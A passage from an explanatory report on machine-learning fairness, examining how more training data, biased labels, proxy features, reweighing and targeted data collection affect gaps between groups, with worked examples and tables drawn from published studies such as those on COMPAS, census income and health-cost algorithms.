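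Zhioua and colleagues recommend measuring discrimination with AUC or the overall error rate when data are scarce, because gaps in these measures change less with sample size. In the calculation above, however, both gaps are zero for every value of w, because the classifier's overall error rate is 0.5 − 0.4w in both groups and its AUC is always 0.5 within each group. Neither measure shows that the classifier rejects nearly every qualified woman when w is close to 1.

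### Adding people from one group

Zhioua and colleagues next fixed the training set at 1,000 rows and varied each group's share of it, down to a fraction of a percent. When men and women had similar positive rates, extreme shares widened the gap, as the usual concern about under-representation would predict. In the very unequal data, the gap was widest when the groups were roughly balanced and narrower when one group was nearly absent. A classifier trained on only a few women can't learn much about how women's recorded outcomes differ from men's.

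They found the same pattern when they added people. Starting with 100 men from a Dutch census data set, they increased the number of women from 2 to 100, using 50 random samples at each size. The gap grew on every measure except AUC. It also grew when they kept 100 women and added men. But when they added only women with the positive outcome, the gap narrowed.

Adding randomly chosen records preserves the recorded relationship between sex and outcome and gives the classifier more evidence of it. Adding only records of successful women weakens that relationship, but the training set then no longer represents the population it came from.

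The Dutch results also complicate the explanation based on feature importance. Sex became more important to the predictions in all three experiments, including the one in which the gap narrowed. Importance measures how strongly a feature influences predictions, so a classifier can rely more on sex while treating women better. Feature importance is therefore useful evidence that a classifier has learned about sex, but it can't show on its own that the gap has grown.

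More data had a different effect when Zhioua and colleagues combined it with a correction called reweighing. Reweighing gives each training row a weight based on its group and outcome, so that both groups have the same positive rate after weighting. In the very unequal data, the gap approached zero as the reweighed training set grew. With small training sets, reweighing had much less effect.

The weights may explain this. If half the people are men, and 90% of men and 10% of women have positive outcomes, each man with a negative outcome counts as 5 people and each man with a positive outcome counts as 0.56. A training set of 20 people would typically include one man with a negative outcome, who would carry half the total weight of all the men. The classifier would learn from his features as if they were typical. In a set of 2,000, about 100 men would share that half of the weight.

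Reweighing also kept the gap close to zero when one group was nearly absent. A second method, GerryFair, which builds fairness constraints into training, also worked better with more data, but it widened the gap when a group was severely under-represented. Zhioua and colleagues warn that common correction methods fail when groups are poorly represented, but their results support this more for GerryFair than for reweighing.

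### More examples or more features?

The view that more training examples don't improve fairness comes largely from Zhang and Harman's *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (2021). They found that a larger feature set improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. More training examples did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the features were insufficient. The proposed explanation is that a classifier learns the bias of a source more precisely when it is trained on more examples from that source.

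Langenberg, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested both claims in *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making*. They used logistic regression on COMPAS and on records of 20,836 American law students, where the classifier predicted who would pass the bar exam. They trained on 10% to 90% of each data set and averaged the results over ten random splits. The classifier became slightly less fair as the COMPAS training set grew, but training set size had no significant effect on fairness for the law students.

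Accuracy did not improve in either data set, so the smallest training sets probably already contained enough examples for this model. Even 10% of the law-school data is about 2,000 students. The results for the largest training sets are less precise because training on 90% of the law students left only about 2,000 for testing, and roughly 330 of them were not white.

Reweighing the training data had a much larger effect on discrimination than changing its size. Before reweighing, the COMPAS classifier labeled Black defendants low-risk 26 percentage points less often than white defendants. Afterward, it labeled Black defendants low-risk 4 points more often than white defendants, and its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.5%.

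Langenberg and colleagues only partly agreed with Zhang and Harman about the effect of adding features. Adding features one by one to the COMPAS classifier improved both fairness and accuracy, but most of the improvement came from a single feature, the number of earlier offenses. When the classifier included that feature from the start, adding the others did not improve fairness further. In the law-school data, adding measures of academic performance widened the gap. Langenberg and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on which features a developer adds rather than how many.

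The Wisconsin data support this. Li and colleagues added nine facts about each defendant's zip code area, including median income and the share of residents who had attended college. The new features narrowed the gaps for both kinds of classifier, even though neighborhood data can serve as a proxy for race and has had the opposite effect in COMPAS. Adding race itself to the Wisconsin data widened the gaps. Neither change affected accuracy much.

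Training separate classifiers for Black and white defendants, which also lets predictions depend on race, had a similar effect. With XGBoost, replacing a single classifier trained on both groups with separate ones increased the false positive gap from 3.0 points to 9.7 and the false negative gap from 3.2 to 12.7. Accuracy for Black defendants rose by only 0.6 points.

### Gaps that change sign in small samples

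The gaps discussed so far are averages. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, studied how much the gap varies from one sample to another. They used about 400,000 short biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations, and drew 50 samples each of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies. For each sample, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict occupation using 70% of the biographies, and tested it on the other 30%.

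The gaps varied more between smaller samples. In most samples of 10,000 or 20,000, the model recognized a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons, but in some the gap went the other way. A developer with one such data set could reach the wrong conclusion about which gender the model disadvantages. The average gap also differed between sample sizes.

The number of surgeons explains much of this. Women make up 15% of the surgeons in the data, and a sample of 10,000 biographies includes 51 female surgeons. About 15 of them are in the test set, so one changed prediction moves their false negative rate by almost 7 percentage points. The model labeled an average of 41 people in the whole test set as surgeons, compared with 903 in the largest samples.

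Jourdan and colleagues found that the gap in selection rates varied least, and they recommend this measure for small data sets. Part of its stability comes from the gap being small to begin with. If the model labels 41 out of 3,000 people as surgeons, the selection rate is 1.4%, so the rates for men and women can differ by only a few points, and the gap will vary little in absolute terms. Jourdan and colleagues caution that the choice of measure should depend on what it means for the application.

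Their design can't separate the effects of training size and test size, because both grew together. Some of the instability comes from differences in what the classifiers learned, and some from measuring the gap on only a few people. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every classifier on about 300,000 cases.

Larger samples made the gaps in the biography data more consistent without removing them. With 120,000 biographies, all three measures still showed gaps favoring men among surgeons. All three showed gaps favoring women among physicians, who were almost evenly split between women and men. Jourdan and colleagues had expected the physician gap to be zero or to favor men.

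### Bias amplification in image data

A classifier can reproduce an inequality in its training data exactly, reduce it or exaggerate it. Bias amplification is how much larger the difference between groups is in the classifier's predictions than in the recorded outcomes. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues measured it in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) using CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

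They called a random half of the categories positive and the other half negative, and inverted the colors of some of the images to create two artificial groups. They could control how strongly group and outcome were related by inverting more negative images than positive ones. For example, if they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, 80% of the normal images would be positive but only 20% of the inverted ones. If a classifier then called 84% of the normal images and 16% of the inverted ones positive, it would widen the difference between the groups from 60 points to 68, a bias amplification of 8 points.

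Hall and colleagues trained 110-layer neural networks on between 10% and 100% of the training images, using 20 different random assignments of the categories. They adjusted the length of training so that every network received the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data. Bias amplification was low for the smallest training sets, rose as the sets grew, and then fell.

Hall and colleagues suggest that a network trained on very few images memorizes accidental details and fails to learn the relationship between inversion and outcome. With somewhat more data, it learns that relationship, which is easy to detect. With even more data, it gets better at recognizing the objects themselves and depends less on whether an image is inverted.

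Other results support this account. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to detect the inversion but could not yet recognize the objects well. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two tasks, so that inversion was the outcome and the type of object was the group, the networks at first reduced the inequality instead of amplifying it. Very small networks also amplified bias more than medium-sized ones, presumably because they had to rely on whatever was easiest to detect.

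Zero amplification is a modest goal, because a classifier that met it in the example above would still call 80% of one group and 20% of the other positive. In Wisconsin, amplification was negative, with a 4.7-point gap between Black and white defendants in XGBoost's selections and a 6.1-point gap in recorded reoffending, but the classifier still had unequal error rates. Hall and colleagues also tested only yes-or-no predictions and two artificial groups. Their experiment is better evidence of how a neural network can come to rely on group membership than of how many examples a real system needs.

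### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments by size and by whether the classifier could use group membership directly.

| Study | Training examples | Group membership available as a feature? | Effect of more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, census income | 1,000 to 10,000 | No | False negative gap fell by 40% |
| Li and colleagues, reoffending | 1,000 to 500,000 | No | Gaps changed by less than about 1 point |
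| Zhioua and colleagues, very unequal data | Tens to thousands | Yes | Gaps grew |
| Langenberg and colleagues, COMPAS | Hundreds to thousands | Yes | Gaps grew slightly |
| Langenberg and colleagues, law students | About 2,000 to 19,000 | Yes | No significant effect |
| Jourdan and colleagues, biographies | 7,000 to 84,000 | Indirectly, through names and pronouns | Gaps became more stable |
| Hall and colleagues, images | 10% to 100% of the training set | Indirectly, through inverted colors | Amplification rose, then fell |

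The effect of adding data depends on the starting size, but the total number of rows can be a misleading measure of it. Chen and colleagues' smallest training sets contained about 300 women, of whom only about 30 were high earners. Increasing the total to 10,000 raised the number of high-earning women to about 300, so it is not surprising that the forests became better at recognizing them. A Wisconsin training set of 1,000 already contained about 225 Black defendants, around 100 of whom had reoffended. Before buying data, a developer should count the examples for each combination of group and outcome, because a group's false negative rate depends on how well the classifier has learned to recognize that group's positive cases.

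A more flexible model can keep learning from additional data for longer. Logistic regression with a few features improved little after 1,000 court cases, while the neural networks in the image experiment kept improving up to the full training set. Further learning can narrow a gap between groups if the model learns patterns that matter for the smaller group, or widen it if the model learns to infer who belongs to which group. If accuracy has stopped rising, extra rows from the same source are unlikely to change the gap.

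Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare results on the same measure. Chen and colleagues' 40% reduction applies to false negatives, and their fitted curves implied no such improvement for false positives. With XGBoost in Wisconsin, training sets of 1,000 gave a wider false positive gap but a narrower false negative gap than larger sets. Measures can disagree even when the training set size is fixed. In the biography study, when Jourdan and colleagues neutralized names and gendered words in the largest samples, the surgeon gap narrowed in selection rates and in the share of real surgeons recognized, but widened in the share of predicted surgeons who were surgeons.

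The amount of inequality in the source probably explains the largest differences. When the recorded positive rates are 90% for one group and 10% for the other, group membership is such a strong predictor that any classifier able to detect it will learn to use it as data accumulate. Race is a much weaker predictor in Wisconsin, where the rates are 46% and 40%, and leaving it out of the features limits the effect further.

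The gap need not keep growing, even in very unequal data. In the image experiment, the photographs contained enough information to identify the objects, so a network with enough examples could rely less on inversion. In Zhioua and colleagues' altered data, the other features apparently could not replace sex, and the classifiers relied on it more at every step. This may also be why Zhang and Harman found that extra examples did harm when the features were insufficient. If a lender's records show very different repayment rates for two groups, a better measure of each applicant's finances could give the classifier something more useful to learn from than group membership, but another 100,000 rows with the same columns could not.

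## What does more data do when the labels are biased?

The experiments on training-set size used the recorded outcomes as ground truth. If those records are wrong more often for one group, a classifier trained on more of them learns the errors more reliably. Extra rows still reduce variance, but the predictions converge to the wrong values.

### A majority vote on biased records

Suppose an employer trains a classifier on managers' past judgments of who was qualified. Among applicants with one particular profile, such as a certain degree and three years' experience, 65% are truly qualified in both groups. The managers judged group A correctly but recorded 30% of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. The share of group B recorded as qualified is then

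0.65 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

which is below the 0.5 cut-off. A very simple classifier would take a majority vote among past applicants with the same profile and group. The table shows how often that vote would favor a new applicant from group B.

| Past applicants with this profile | Accepted, if labels are correct | Accepted, if labels are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94% | 32% |
| 250 | Over 99.9% | 7% |
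| 2,500 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.001% |

With 25 biased labels, the classifier makes the right decision for group B about a third of the time, by luck, but with 2,500 it almost never does. These applicants would be far better served by 25 correct labels than by 2,500 biased ones. Group A's labels are correct, so the difference in acceptance between the groups grows from 62 percentage points to 100 as labels are added.

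Random mistakes have a different effect. If a clerk swapped a random 30% of the labels, the recorded rate would be 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 0.56. That is still above the cut-off, so a larger sample would make the correct decision more certain. Random swaps move the recorded rate toward 0.5 but can't push it past 0.5 unless more than half the labels are wrong, whereas errors that all go in one direction can do so with fewer.

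Label bias reverses only some decisions. When managers miss 30% of qualified applicants, the recorded rate drops below the 50% cut-off only for profiles whose true rate is between 50% and about 71%. Stronger applicants from group B still pass, although they would rank lower than they should if the employer ranked people by score.

### Accurate records of the wrong outcome

In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) judge labels against the outcome the developer really wants to predict, and distinguish several sources of label bias. The managers' judgments are an example of human labeling bias. Instruments can also produce biased labels. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

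In other cases the record is accurate but measures something else. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programs for people with complex needs. The algorithm did not use race, and its label was each patient's medical costs in the following year.

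Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with their medical records. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust of the health system kept some Black patients from getting care. A classifier that predicts costs well will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are.

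The usual checks would not have revealed the difference in health between Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the algorithm was well calibrated for costs. Records from another million patients would have made its cost predictions more precise but would not have removed the difference in health.

The researchers then simulated a program that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Changing the label from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions nearly doubled the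 Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. When the label was avoidable cost, the share was 21.0%.

A label can measure the intended outcome correctly and still reflect earlier discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of employers who are less likely to hire people with disabilities, which makes it harder for those people to repay loans. A bank's repayment records could then be entirely accurate. Whether to call this label bias depends on what the bank is trying to predict.

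### Missing people, wrong labels and proxy features

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the harm from biased labels with the harm from leaving people out of the data. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They analyzed the Adult census data once by gender and once by marital status, which gave eight comparisons in all.

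In each comparison, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In separate runs, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test sets as random samples of the original data and repeated every run ten times. Group membership was not among the features, so they also measured how well it could be predicted from them, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

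The table shows the gap in false negative rates, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tables and neural networks on the images.

| Data and groups | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for identifying the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
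| COMPAS reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime by community, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Under-representation had little effect. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed no gap in the table by more than 3 points. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two comparisons, Adult by gender and the chest X-rays, and narrowed it for marital status. Removing the disadvantaged communities from the crime training data reduced a random forest's gap from 33 points to 16. The gap also narrowed in Zhioua and colleagues' very unequal data when one group was nearly absent.

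These results don't show that a classifier can do without examples of a group. The Adult dataset is so large that a fifth of the women in the training set is still well over a thousand people. Removing that last fifth caused most of the decline in performance. With no women in the training data, logistic regression correctly identified 41% of high-earning women instead of 53%.

Wrong labels did more harm. Flipping the labels of 20% of high-earning women reduced the share of these women that logistic regression recognized from 53% to 40%, and flipping 80% reduced it to 7%. The share of high-earning men it recognized stayed at about 60%. In the chest X-rays, flipping all the women's positive labels reduced the share of the women's conditions that the network detected from 44% to 3%.

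COMPAS is an exception only in the size of its gap, which was smaller when all the labels were flipped than in the original data. The classifier had become much worse for everyone. The positive outcome here is not reoffending, and the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, classed every non-reoffender of both races as a future reoffender, so its gap was zero.

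#### How proxy features direct the harm

The last column of the table helps explain which groups the wrong labels affect. In COMPAS, the other features indicate race only roughly, so wrong labels for Black defendants also lower the scores of white defendants who resemble them. A patient's sex can be identified almost perfectly from an X-ray, so the network can learn the wrong labels for women and still diagnose men normally.

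In the hiring example, suppose that 40% of applicants with the profile belong to group B and that no feature reveals group membership. The recorded rate for the whole profile is then 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.455, or 57.2%, and the classifier accepts everyone with the profile. If the employer adds a column that reveals group membership, the classifier can separate the two rates and reject the applicants from group B. It then predicts the managers' judgments more accurately but makes worse decisions.

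Ceccon and colleagues tested this by repeatedly deleting the feature most closely related to gender from the Adult data. As gender became harder to infer, each additional flipped label widened the gap less. The same procedure made less difference in the Folktables employment data, where the proxies were weak from the start.

#### Is leaving a group out better than using its biased labels?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that under-representation causes less discrimination than people usually assume, and that label bias combined with proxies can be far more harmful. They also suggest that leaving a group out of the training data may be better than including it with even mildly biased labels. When 20% of positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. But most of those differences were smaller than the variation between runs. For the crime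 data, for example, the difference was 11 points with a standard deviation of 17. The clearest case was marital status, where removing the group helped even before any labels were flipped.

The comparison also favors their conclusion because they changed positive labels to negative and then measured false negatives, the error that this change produces most directly. The ranking can reverse with another model. When a random forest predicted income, flipping 20% of high-earning women's labels widened the gap from 10 points to 20, but removing all the women widened it to 30. The evidence is therefore strong that moderate label bias does more harm than moderate under-representation, but not that it does more harm than having no examples from a group at all.

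The original labels may also be incorrect. The researchers call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they did not alter them, so any errors already in the COMPAS records remained in both the training and the test data.

They advise using scarce, carefully labeled examples from disadvantaged groups for testing before using them for training. This is sensible if a group already has thousands of training examples, but less so if it has almost none.

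### Buying more biased labels

Developers often have plenty of unlabeled examples and pay people to label some of them. Active learning methods choose which examples to label next, and some also try to reduce the gap between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky tested what happens when the labels collected with these methods are biased.

The first experiment treated the Adult income labels as a biased record of what people deserved to earn. Its "true" labels were made by changing the labels of randomly chosen low-earning women to positive until women had the same positive rate as men. Each method started with five labeled women and five labeled men, then acquired up to 200 more of the original labels, one at a time.

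One method collected labels for examples that had uncertain predictions and were expected to make the groups' results more equal. As it collected more labels, the difference in accuracy between women and men shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the true labels. The recorded labels made predictions look more accurate for women than for men, when the predictions were actually less accurate for women.

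For example, suppose a classifier initially predicts a low income for everyone. About 31% of men and 11% of women in the data have high recorded incomes, so its accuracy is 69% for men and 89% for women. By the true labels, its accuracy is 69% for both. Suppose more data then helps it recognize some high-earning men, raising its accuracy for men to 80%, while nothing changes for women. The accuracy gap falls from 20 points to 9 by the recorded labels but rises from 0 to 11 by the true labels.

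The experiment exaggerates how badly a real classifier would do, because the researchers picked women at random and no feature could identify which ones. The researchers say the simulation isn't meant to estimate what anyone deserves to earn. It is better evidence that the two gaps can move in opposite directions than of the size of the true gap.

A second experiment used real labels. About ten crowd workers had judged whether each of 1,471 Twitter posts was offensive. As the biased label for each post, the researchers used the judgment of the worker who showed the most bias against African American English. As the true label, they used an earlier majority vote by people told to consider context. The classifier started with 10 posts and acquired 600 more labels in batches of 10. The gap in accuracy again approached zero when measured against the biased labels, but grew when measured against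 the true labels.

The experiment deliberately tested a worst case, since few companies would collect all their labels from their most biased workers. The better labels may also contain some bias, so the experiment could understate the true gap.

Biased labels can also direct spending on data to the wrong group. Adaptive sampling, another method in the study, buys more examples from whichever group has worse results. If the recorded labels make women look like the advantaged group, it buys more labels for men. Biased labels also made comparisons between methods misleading. In both experiments, the method that looked fairest when measured with the biased labels was the least fair when measured with the better ones.

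### Why the test set hides the problem

A test set held out from the same records contains the same kind of label errors as the training set. In the hiring example, the employer could compare two classifiers, one that accepts group B applicants with the 65% profile and one that rejects them.

| Decision for group B | Error by recorded labels | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 54.5% | 35% |
| Refuse | 45.5% | 65% |

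The classifier that is wrong nearly twice as often scores better on the test set. A larger test set would only make the employer more confident in the wrong choice. For this reason, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that developers should evaluate both accuracy and fairness on data with the bias removed.

Biased labels distort some measures more than others. If managers overlook qualified people at random, the ones they record correctly are still typical of all qualified people, so the false negative rate computed from the recorded labels is accurate on average. That rate would be high in group B for a classifier that turns away nearly everyone in the group.

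But managers rarely make errors at random. Suppose 100 people in group B are qualified, and managers reject the 30 who have foreign degrees. A classifier that learns to reject applicants with foreign degrees and accept the other 70 rejects 30% of the qualified applicants. Its recorded false negative rate is still 0%, because all 30 rejections count as correct in the test set.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign of biased labels that developers can compute without more accurate labels. It is how much better a classifier separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. When they flipped labels in the disadvantaged group, this gap grew in nearly every data set, though barely in COMPAS. However, the gap would also appear if all the labels were correct but the disadvantaged group's outcomes were harder to predict from the available features.

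The recorded data alone can't show whether the managers missed qualified applicants. A recorded rate of 45.5% could mean that 65% of these applicants were qualified and the managers missed three in ten of them, or that 45.5% were qualified and the managers made no mistakes. The employer needs outside evidence, such as new reviews by people who can't see which group an applicant belongs to. If the managers did miss three in ten, 36% of the group B applicants with this profile whom they recorded as unqualified would be qualified, and a review of 200 such files should find about 70 qualified applicants.

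### Relabeling and removing suspect examples

If the employer knew which labels were wrong, correcting them would restore the recorded rate to 65%. Out of 100 group B applicants with the profile, managers recorded about 45 as qualified and 55 as unqualified, and about 20 of those 55 labels are wrong. Deleting those 20 records instead would raise the recorded rate to about 57%, which is enough for the classifier to accept the profile. But the wrong labels are hard to find without reviewing every file.

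Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, look for them through the classifier's own decisions:

1. Create many pairs of artificial people who are alike except for an attribute such as race.
2. Find the pairs that receive different predictions.
3. In each pair, assume that the person whose prediction is less certain is the one treated unfairly.
4. Rank the training examples by how much they contributed to those unfair predictions.
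5. Remove the top-ranked examples a little at a time, retraining after each step, and stop when the share of pairs treated differently no longer falls.

They illustrate this with seven invented loan decisions, including the bank's refusal of a Black applicant with a high income. A classifier trained on all seven treated the two members of a pair differently in 181 of 700 pairs (26%). Removing that decision from the training data reduced this to one pair. Removing the next example on the list as well raised the share to 16%, so the method stops after removing one example.

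That next example was a Black applicant with the highest possible income whom the bank had approved. Nothing suggests that the approval was wrong, and it is probably the best evidence in the table that race should not matter. The ranking shows which examples affect the predictions most, and those examples can have correct labels.

In tests on six real data sets, Verma and colleagues often reduced the share of pairs treated differently to zero and improved accuracy. Their method beat seven other approaches on both measures, but was only about average on statistical disparity, which compares whole groups. The pair test is also easy to pass. In the loan example, a classifier that used only income and wealth would always score zero, since those are the same for both people in each pair. It could still reject most people in one group if it had learned from the bank's past decisions to use wealth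 as a proxy for race.

In *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) combine removal with relabeling. For each training example, they train a classifier on all the others and check whether changing the person's protected attribute would change the prediction. They remove the most suspect approvals from the favored group and the most suspect refusals from the other group until both have the same positive rate. The method outperformed existing ones in 84.6% of their comparisons. However, it assumes that the groups should have equal positive rates, which would be wrong for an outcome that really is more common in one group.

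General-purpose cleaning tools make no such assumption about groups, but they can also do harm. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues found that the kinds of automatic error detection and repair that companies commonly use can make a classifier's predictions less fair.

The hiring example suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a tool marks a label as suspicious whenever it differs from the prediction of a model trained on the rest of the data. The model rejects group B applicants with the 65% profile, so the tool marks the labels of the 45.5% whom managers recorded as qualified, all of which are correct. Deleting or "repairing" these labels would remove the remaining evidence that anyone in group B with this profile is qualified.

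### Using a fairness constraint to correct the labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a developer can use a fairness constraint to recover the right decisions without finding individual label errors, if the errors follow a certain pattern. Their main result concerns equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal false negative rates.

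Suppose the hiring example has a second profile, with a true qualification rate of 35% in both groups, and half of each group has each profile. The best classifier accepts the 65% profile and refuses the 35% profile. In group B, managers again record 30% of qualified applicants as unqualified, so the recorded rates are 45.5% and 24.5%. Both are below 50%, so a classifier trained without a constraint refuses everyone in group B.

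The next table shows how the best classifier would look if the employer tested it on the recorded labels.

| | Group A | Group B, true labels | Group B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The false negative rate stays the same because managers overlook the same proportion of qualified people in both profiles. The best classifier therefore satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records. A classifier that refuses everyone in group B has a false negative rate of 100% there, so it can satisfy equal opportunity only by refusing everyone in group A too. That would raise the error in group A from 35% to 50%, but lower the recorded error in group B only from 39.5% to 35%. The best classifier therefore has the lowest recorded error of any that satisfies equal opportunity,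 as long as group B makes up less than about 77% of applicants.

Equalized odds rules out the best classifier here, because its false positive rate by the recorded labels is 42% in group B and 35% in group A. Group B's rate appears too high because the managers marked some deserving people as undeserving. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. That seems right if qualified people from group B are missing from the data, but too strong if wrong labels are the only problem. In this example, the best classifier satisfies demographic parity because it accepts half of each group.

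Reweighing also works in this example. If each recorded positive in group B counts as 1.86 people, the two groups have equal positive rates, and the 65% profile has more positive weight than negative weight. But reweighing can fail when some records are missing and others are wrong. Suppose group B has 600 unqualified and 200 qualified people, and the qualified ones are easy to recognize from their features. If two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data and managers mislabel half of the qualified people, the records show 100 positives and 300 negatives. The positive rate is still 25%, so reweighing changes nothing and doesn't correct the wrong labels. Equal opportunity can still recover the right classifier if group A is large enough.

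More data becomes useful again with a suitable constraint or the right weights. Blum and Stangl's proofs assume unlimited data, and a larger sample brings a real classifier closer to the one they describe. The proofs also assume that group A's labels are correct, that both groups have the same true base rate and are equally predictable, and that managers overlook qualified people at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate classifier is already fair and robust and the bias satisfies certain conditions.

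The assumption about base rates matters most, because the employer can't confirm it from the recorded labels. If the managers had made no mistakes and the true rates in group B were 45.5% and 24.5%, the records would be identical. The constraint would still make the classifier accept group B applicants with the stronger profile, and it would be wrong about 54.5% of them. An independent review of a few hundred files would help the employer tell these situations apart, but another 100,000 of the managers' judgments would not.

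## Is it better to collect more examples of the under-represented group?

A lender that can afford 1,000 new records has to decide whose records to buy. If group B's borrowers differ from group A's in ways that a classifier has to learn, records from group B usually narrow the gap more, and they can also reduce the lender's overall error more. If the groups don't differ in these ways, the choice makes little difference.

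### Dividing 1,000 new examples

Suppose again that the lender has 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B. Each group's error is 2/√n plus a floor, where n is the number of examples from that group and the floor is 0.10 for A and 0.13 for B. Group B makes up a tenth of future applicants.

| New examples | Error in A | Error in B | Gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.193 | 0.072 | 0.1283 |
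| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.070 | 0.1271 |
| 1,000 from B | 0.121 | 0.175 | 0.054 | 0.1264 |

Buying records in the old proportions adds only 100 examples from group B, while buying 1,000 records from group B alone doubles its sample. The lender would need about 22,000 new records in the old proportions to narrow the gap by the same amount.

The targeted purchase also reduces overall error more, even though nine in ten applicants belong to group A. Group A's learning curve is already nearly flat, so another record from A improves the classifier very little. At the starting sizes, one more record from B reduces overall error three times as much as one more from A. If records from B cost more than three times as much, a lender who cared only about overall error would do better to buy from A, but that would widen the gap slightly.

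### How much do groups learn from each other's data?

These curves assume that group B learns nothing from group A's records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, relaxed that assumption by adding a term for the size of the whole training set:

error of group g = σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total, and δ is the floor. If σ is zero, only the total matters, so the lender can ignore the mix of groups. If τ is zero, other groups' examples don't help this group, as in the table above.

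Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five data sets by training classifiers on many mixes and sizes of training data. The next table shows how much each term shrinks when its sample size doubles, calculated from their exponents.

| Data and group | Own-group term, if the group's examples double | Shared term, if the total doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, animals | 28% | Term is negligible |
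| Skin images, patients 55 and over | 13% | Term is negligible |
| Skin images, patients under 55 | 9% | 19% |
| Book reviews, history | 5% | 23% |
| Book reviews, fantasy | 1% | 24% |
| Adult income, women | 1% | 34% |
| Adult income, men | 14% | 29% |

A classifier that sorted photographs by whether their subjects move by air or by land learned about animals almost entirely from pictures of animals. In the book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more, presumably because people praise history and fantasy in much the same words. The percentages don't show how large each term is, and Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameters can fit the same data.

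The model also gives a rule for dividing a budget. If p and q are the same for every group, the mix that minimizes overall error gives each group a share proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ is the group's share of the target population. For the lender, p is 0.5 and σ is the same for both groups, so group B's share should be 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%. That is nearly twice its share of applicants. Out of 11,000 records, about 2,065 should come from B, so the lender should spend the whole budget for 1,000 new records on group B, even if it has no interest in fairness.

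The rule is only a rough guide, because the exponents often differed between groups in the real data.

A developer can estimate the curves from a pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 reviews from each of the two book genres. They used the fitted curves to choose the mix of genres for a new training set, aiming to minimize error on the worse-served genre. On average, this mix gave that genre a lower error than equal or proportional sampling, without raising overall error.

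But the recommendations varied a lot between pilots. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for a set of 40,000. A pilot can guide the next purchase of similar size, but a developer should fit the curves again before making a much larger one.

The cost of collecting an example can also differ between groups. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) presents a sampling strategy that accounts for each group's cost per example and estimated learning rate. The strategy outperformed equal and proportional sampling.

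### Balancing men and women in chest X-rays

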